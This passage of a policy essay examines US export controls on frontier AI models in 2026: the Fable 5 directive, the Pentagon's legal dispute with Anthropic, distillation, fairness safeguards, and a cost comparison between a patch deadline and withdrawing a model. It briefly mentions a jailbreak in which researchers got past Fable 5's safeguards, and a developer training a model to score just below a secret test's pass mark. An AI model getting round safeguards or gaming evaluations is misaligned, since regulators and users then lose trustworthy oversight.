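Suppose the engineer leaves her job and joins Anthropic. The legal case for restricting her access is now much stronger, because she may work with the weights themselves. Restricting her access could also do more damage. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards that worried the government, and make it harder to hire from abroad.

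Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would keep most of these companies' engineers away from their own companies' best models. This overstates the effect, because the rule does not cover the many foreign-born engineers who have become citizens or permanent residents. The share who need a licence must be smaller than 70%, though it could still include people whom a company cannot easily replace.

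A developer can limit this damage by controlling who may copy the weights. Most staff can work through the same kind of interface that customers use, and only a small group needs the weights themselves. Restricting copying also protects against theft by Americans, which a nationality rule does not prevent.

### Copies and substitutes

Distillation is hard to stop at a border because each request can look ordinary. A foreign developer that wanted 10 million answers and controlled 1,000 accounts, each asking 500 questions a day, would finish in 20 days. If Anthropic quickly found and closed 900 of the accounts, the remaining 100 would need 200 days. Such detection slows the copying regardless of what nationality the account holders claim. The developer could still open new accounts, but even a complete set of answers would not reproduce all of the original model's abilities.

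When the engineer loses Fable 5, a simpler alternative is to download a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on her employer's computers. An American control on Fable 5 does not restrict a Chinese company's model. Foreign governments can do the same. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the basis for Singapore's national model and for one that the city of Rio de Janeiro published two days after the directive.

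William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on technologies including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find or develop substitutes. He also rejects large-scale exports, because they would sooner or later reach China and Russia. He considers neither policy clearly better and would rather the United States put its effort into innovating faster.

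Substitutes matter less while they are clearly worse. If UK AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is right, a perfect control could deny foreign attackers some cyber abilities for about that long. The June directive kept Fable 5 from foreign users for 18 days, but only because Anthropic withdrew it from Americans too. Controls on weights are more promising, since a developer can keep a few files on guarded servers without knowing every customer's nationality.

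### What a ruling or a new law would change

If a court adopted the bureau's older view of remote access, the engineer could keep using Fable 5, and the department could control only the weights and any answers that contain controlled technology. A ruling for the government could affect more than chatbots. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that offers AI products through the cloud, especially products that look for software flaws.

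A judge could also rule without deciding whether using a model is an export. The court might hold that section 744.22 cannot support a worldwide order, or that officials skipped the process for emerging technologies. The department could then issue a new order limited to the listed countries. That order would not cover the French engineer, but it might cover a Chinese colleague on the same kind of visa.

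The House bill would settle that point in the government's favour. BIS could also act without Congress by adding models with certain abilities to the control list. Mayer Brown describes a holding category for new technologies that BIS might use to do this. All developers would then know which models were covered, but listing a model would not by itself make remote use an export. In July, Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

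Even with a ruling on access or the House bill, officials would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to control. Hoefer describes two possible tests. Officials could control a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare. Or they could control any model with a sensitive ability, which is easier to administer and lets them act before the ability spreads, but could cover nearly every frontier model.

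The choice between the two tests would soon have mattered for Mythos 5. From November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Under the first test, a licence requirement based on those skills would have lost most of its justification that month. Under the second, it could have stayed in force, and the engineer would then have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 but not to download Kimi.

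## Can the power to stop a model be kept fair and proportionate?

Officials have to apply whichever test they choose to particular companies, including some they dislike. Amodei wants the state to be able to block dangerous models and the R Street Institute opposes mandatory clearance, but both worry about political misuse. In 2026 that worry centred on Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted about three months before the June directive.

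### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential.

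Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's reasons were all in a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its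 criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations (quoted in Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

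This ruling is the administration's best answer to the charge of retaliation, but it depends on a broad reading of the law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson replied in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If the majority is right, officials can use a law that also covers saboteurs to exclude a supplier that openly refuses a contract term.

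On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

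### Favouritism in the June decisions

Neither court considered the June directive. EFF argues that the administration "repeatedly singled out one AI company", while Sacks denies that the directive was linked to the Pentagon dispute. The timing and the public hostility support EFF's view. For example, Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. But the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, which would be odd if officials had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic.

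The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier. Amazon loses money when Anthropic's models go offline, which makes its warning more believable. But Rasser (2026), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon is also a competitor. He objects that officials acted on its private report without independent validation or a public written record. The administration's answer is Kessler's statement that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call. Officials could largely settle this dispute by publishing the evaluation's date and an unclassified summary.

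Officials took no action against several rival models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The administration says it was worried about the more powerful model behind Fable 5's filters, and that it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which it thought had similar abilities. That principle is consistent, but if ability was the reason, officials had grounds to object before the launch on 9 June. Instead they approved it, according to a person close to Anthropic. They also treated the two companies differently, since Anthropic faced criminal penalties and OpenAI received a request. One possible reason is that Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

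When Lutnick let listed institutions use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to Axios, he explained only vaguely that he might adjust the requirements "should circumstances change". Officials need to be able to remove a customer quickly if it leaks the model or lets a foreign spy in. But Lutnick's wording would also have let him remove a company for criticising him, and it is unclear how a removed company could have objected. Organisations outside the list had no obvious way to object either. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had asked Trump for an exemption from the original ban and been refused, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

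Officials published no criteria to check their decisions against, so outsiders would have struggled to tell a fair decision from a biased one, though none of this proves favouritism.

### The House letter as a checklist

Four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and asked for a reply by 26 June. The questions cover most of what a fair decision should state. It is unclear whether he replied, but officials have answered some of the questions in other statements.

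| What a fair decision would state | In the directive of 12 June | What officials said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Two grounds in export law | Kessler said the rules required no interagency review |
| Evidence | A general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Kessler referred to a government evaluation and to CAISI |
| Comparison with other models | None reported | Officials said models at or above Mythos's level must go through the government |
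| Chance to fix the problem | None reported | Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |
| Criteria for lifting the order | None; it applied "until further notice" | Lutnick later cited safeguards and Anthropic's promises |

The answer on authority is the fullest, but it is disputed. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that export rules are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The answer on comparison is the weakest. The members had asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard and, if so, for the results, but the answer covered only future models.

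Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) includes questions about informal pressure. It asks what law officials are using when they tell a developer to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative, and how they record such requests. This matters because a company can challenge a written order much more easily than a phone call. The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, and it is unclear whether they got one.

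### What officials need to keep secret

The August framework might answer some of these questions, but the White House has kept it confidential. In September, 28 organisations asked for its publication, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, published by ARI, they accept that some portions may have to stay secret but ask for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

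It is unclear why the White House withheld the whole document. The case for keeping test thresholds secret is fairly strong. A developer that knew the exact tasks and pass mark could train a model to score just below the line without making it much safer. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses in American networks worry the NSA. Neither argument applies to the length of a review, the office in charge, the kinds of ability tested or the way to contest a result. Officials could publish those details and keep the tasks and pass mark secret, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions.

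A developer that fails a secret test needs to know more than the public does. In cases that involve classified evidence, courts normally require the government to give notice, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and allow a written reply before it labels an organisation a national security risk. Lin's order takes this rule from cases about foreign terrorist organisations and about Hesai, which the Pentagon listed as a Chinese military company. Officials may skip these steps if they show a specific need for urgency.

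Anthropic got less than this in June. The Commerce Department would probably say that a working jailbreak was urgent, and that an export licence is different from a public label. No court has decided whether the rule covers such a letter. But officials spent part of 12 June discussing the problem with the company by phone, so they could at least have sent it a page of unclassified evidence.

### Deadlines, courts and civilian control

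Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency, built on CAISI, with legal power to impose emergency remedies. The table compares his plan with the two powers officials used against Anthropic.

| Safeguard | Supply chain designations, March | June directive | Rasser's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Definitions in two statutes | No standard for granting a licence | Remedies that match the seriousness of the finding |
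| Time to respond | None before the sanctions, according to Lin | About 90 minutes, according to Anthropic | A 30-day review before release; 72 hours in an emergency |
| Written reasons | A four-page memorandum | A general risk, without details | A full written determination within 30 days of an emergency |
| Expiry | None under at least one of the laws | None | An order lapses if the agency misses a deadline |
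| Reconsideration | The Pentagon upheld its own decision | Talks with the Commerce Department | Independent validation of the finding |
| Courts | Two rulings, with opposite results | One customer's lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | Judicial review |

An automatic expiry date may protect companies better than a right to sue, because courts are slow. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court on 11 March to suspend the designation. The court refused on 8 April. Even this emergency request took 28 days, longer than the June shutdown, and the final ruling came in September. The San Francisco court suspended its set of sanctions early in the case, but a company cannot count on that.

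When the appeals court refused, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. A public shutdown would also take the model away from customers, including people who use it to defend computer networks. A court might therefore be more willing to suspend an order like the June directive, but it would still need time to hear both sides.

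Civilian control is a separate concern. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA, traditionally a serving general or admiral, decides which models the government reviews. The agency belongs to the Department of War, which also buys AI models and has fought one developer over contract terms. But civilians (Trump, Hegseth and Lutnick) made all of the most disputed decisions of 2026, so moving the power to a civilian office would not by itself have changed them.

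It would help more to separate the people who judge models from the people who buy them or argue with their developers. Michael wrote the memorandum against Anthropic and has publicly called its chief executive a liar. He is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the September accord, where he is building the system through which companies report incidents, and Anthropic has to use it.

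Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and have Congress fund it so that it doesn't depend on industry fees. He would also require unclassified findings and conflict-of-interest rules. The appeals court's majority gives a reason for caution, writing that the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Voters can't remove an agency head with a fixed term, as they can a president. Congress could meet both concerns by letting a cabinet secretary sign the order but allowing it to continue only if the independent agency confirms the evidence.

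Such an agency would need many more people. Rasser reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. He thinks 72 hours is enough for an emergency review because the agency would only check one reported exploit against results it already had. That works for a model the agency has already tested, but much less well for one it hasn't.

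### Steps between doing nothing and shutdown

Officials are less likely to overreact if they have something milder to use. Some American law already recognises this. The Pentagon may use one of the two laws it invoked against Anthropic only when "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Rasser proposes four steps for frontier models:

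- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the model and monitors its use.
- If a model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer narrows access and keeps more detailed logs.
- If a model has a high-risk ability and people can get past its safeguards, the agency restricts it temporarily and requires a fix.
- For an acute threat to national security, the agency issues an emergency order and starts a classified review.

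The two sides would still have disagreed in June about which step applied. Anthropic would have argued for the first and officials probably for the third. To choose a step, the agency would need to estimate the harm the jailbreak adds and the downsides of each remedy.

### When a patch deadline beats withdrawal

All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone finds a jailbreak in a hosted model. A serious attack would cause $2 billion of damage, and each day without the model costs its users $20 million in lost work and weaker defences. Officials can leave the model online and set a deadline for a patch, or withdraw the model until the patch is ready. The patch takes the same time either way.

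The comparison should count only the added chance of an attack that people could not have carried out with other tools. If that chance is 0.1% a day, leaving the model online costs an average of $2 million a day (0.1% of $2 billion). Withdrawal costs $20 million a day, so the patch deadline is better. The two options cost the same when the added chance reaches 1% a day.

In a middle option, the developer blocks all requests related to hacking until the patch is ready. This costs users $4 million a day and prevents 80% of the added attacks. The table gives the average daily cost of each option, including expected damage and the loss to users.

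| Added chance of an attack per day | Patch deadline, model online | Hacking requests blocked | Model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **$0.2 million** | $4 million | $20 million |
| 0.5% | $10 million | **$6 million** | $20 million |
| 2% | $40 million | **$12 million** | $20 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $44 million | **$20 million** |

The cheapest option in each row is in bold. With the middle option available, the patch deadline is cheapest below 0.25% a day, and withdrawal is cheapest only above 4%. Without the middle option, officials would withdraw the model at 1%.

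Officials can use the same figures to help set the deadline. Suppose the added chance starts at 0.05% a day and doubles every week as word of the jailbreak spreads. It would pass 0.25% after about 16 days, so officials could give the developer 16 days to fix it before blocking hacking requests. Without a patch, the chance would pass 4% after about 44 days, and they would withdraw the model.

Officials rarely know the added chance when they first hear of a jailbreak. Suppose they think the jailbreak has a one in ten chance of belonging in the bottom row and a nine in ten chance of belonging in the top row. Leaving the model online or withdrawing it would each cost about $20 million a day on average, while blocking hacking requests would cost about $8 million. The best response is to block those requests for a few days while testers find out which row is right.

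The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If an attack could cause $200 billion of damage, withdrawing the model would become the best option at a daily probability of 0.04% instead of 4%. Officials who fear a catastrophe can therefore justify a shutdown on a very small probability. This is a good reason to make them write down their estimates of the probability and the damage, and let someone else check them.

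Judging by Anthropic's tests, the June jailbreak would belong near the top row, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials who expected a better bypass to follow would have put it lower. A middle option was probably available. Fable 5 already sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic could have widened that filter within its own systems. A wider filter would have blocked some harmless programming work, as the later patch did, but most users could have kept using the model.
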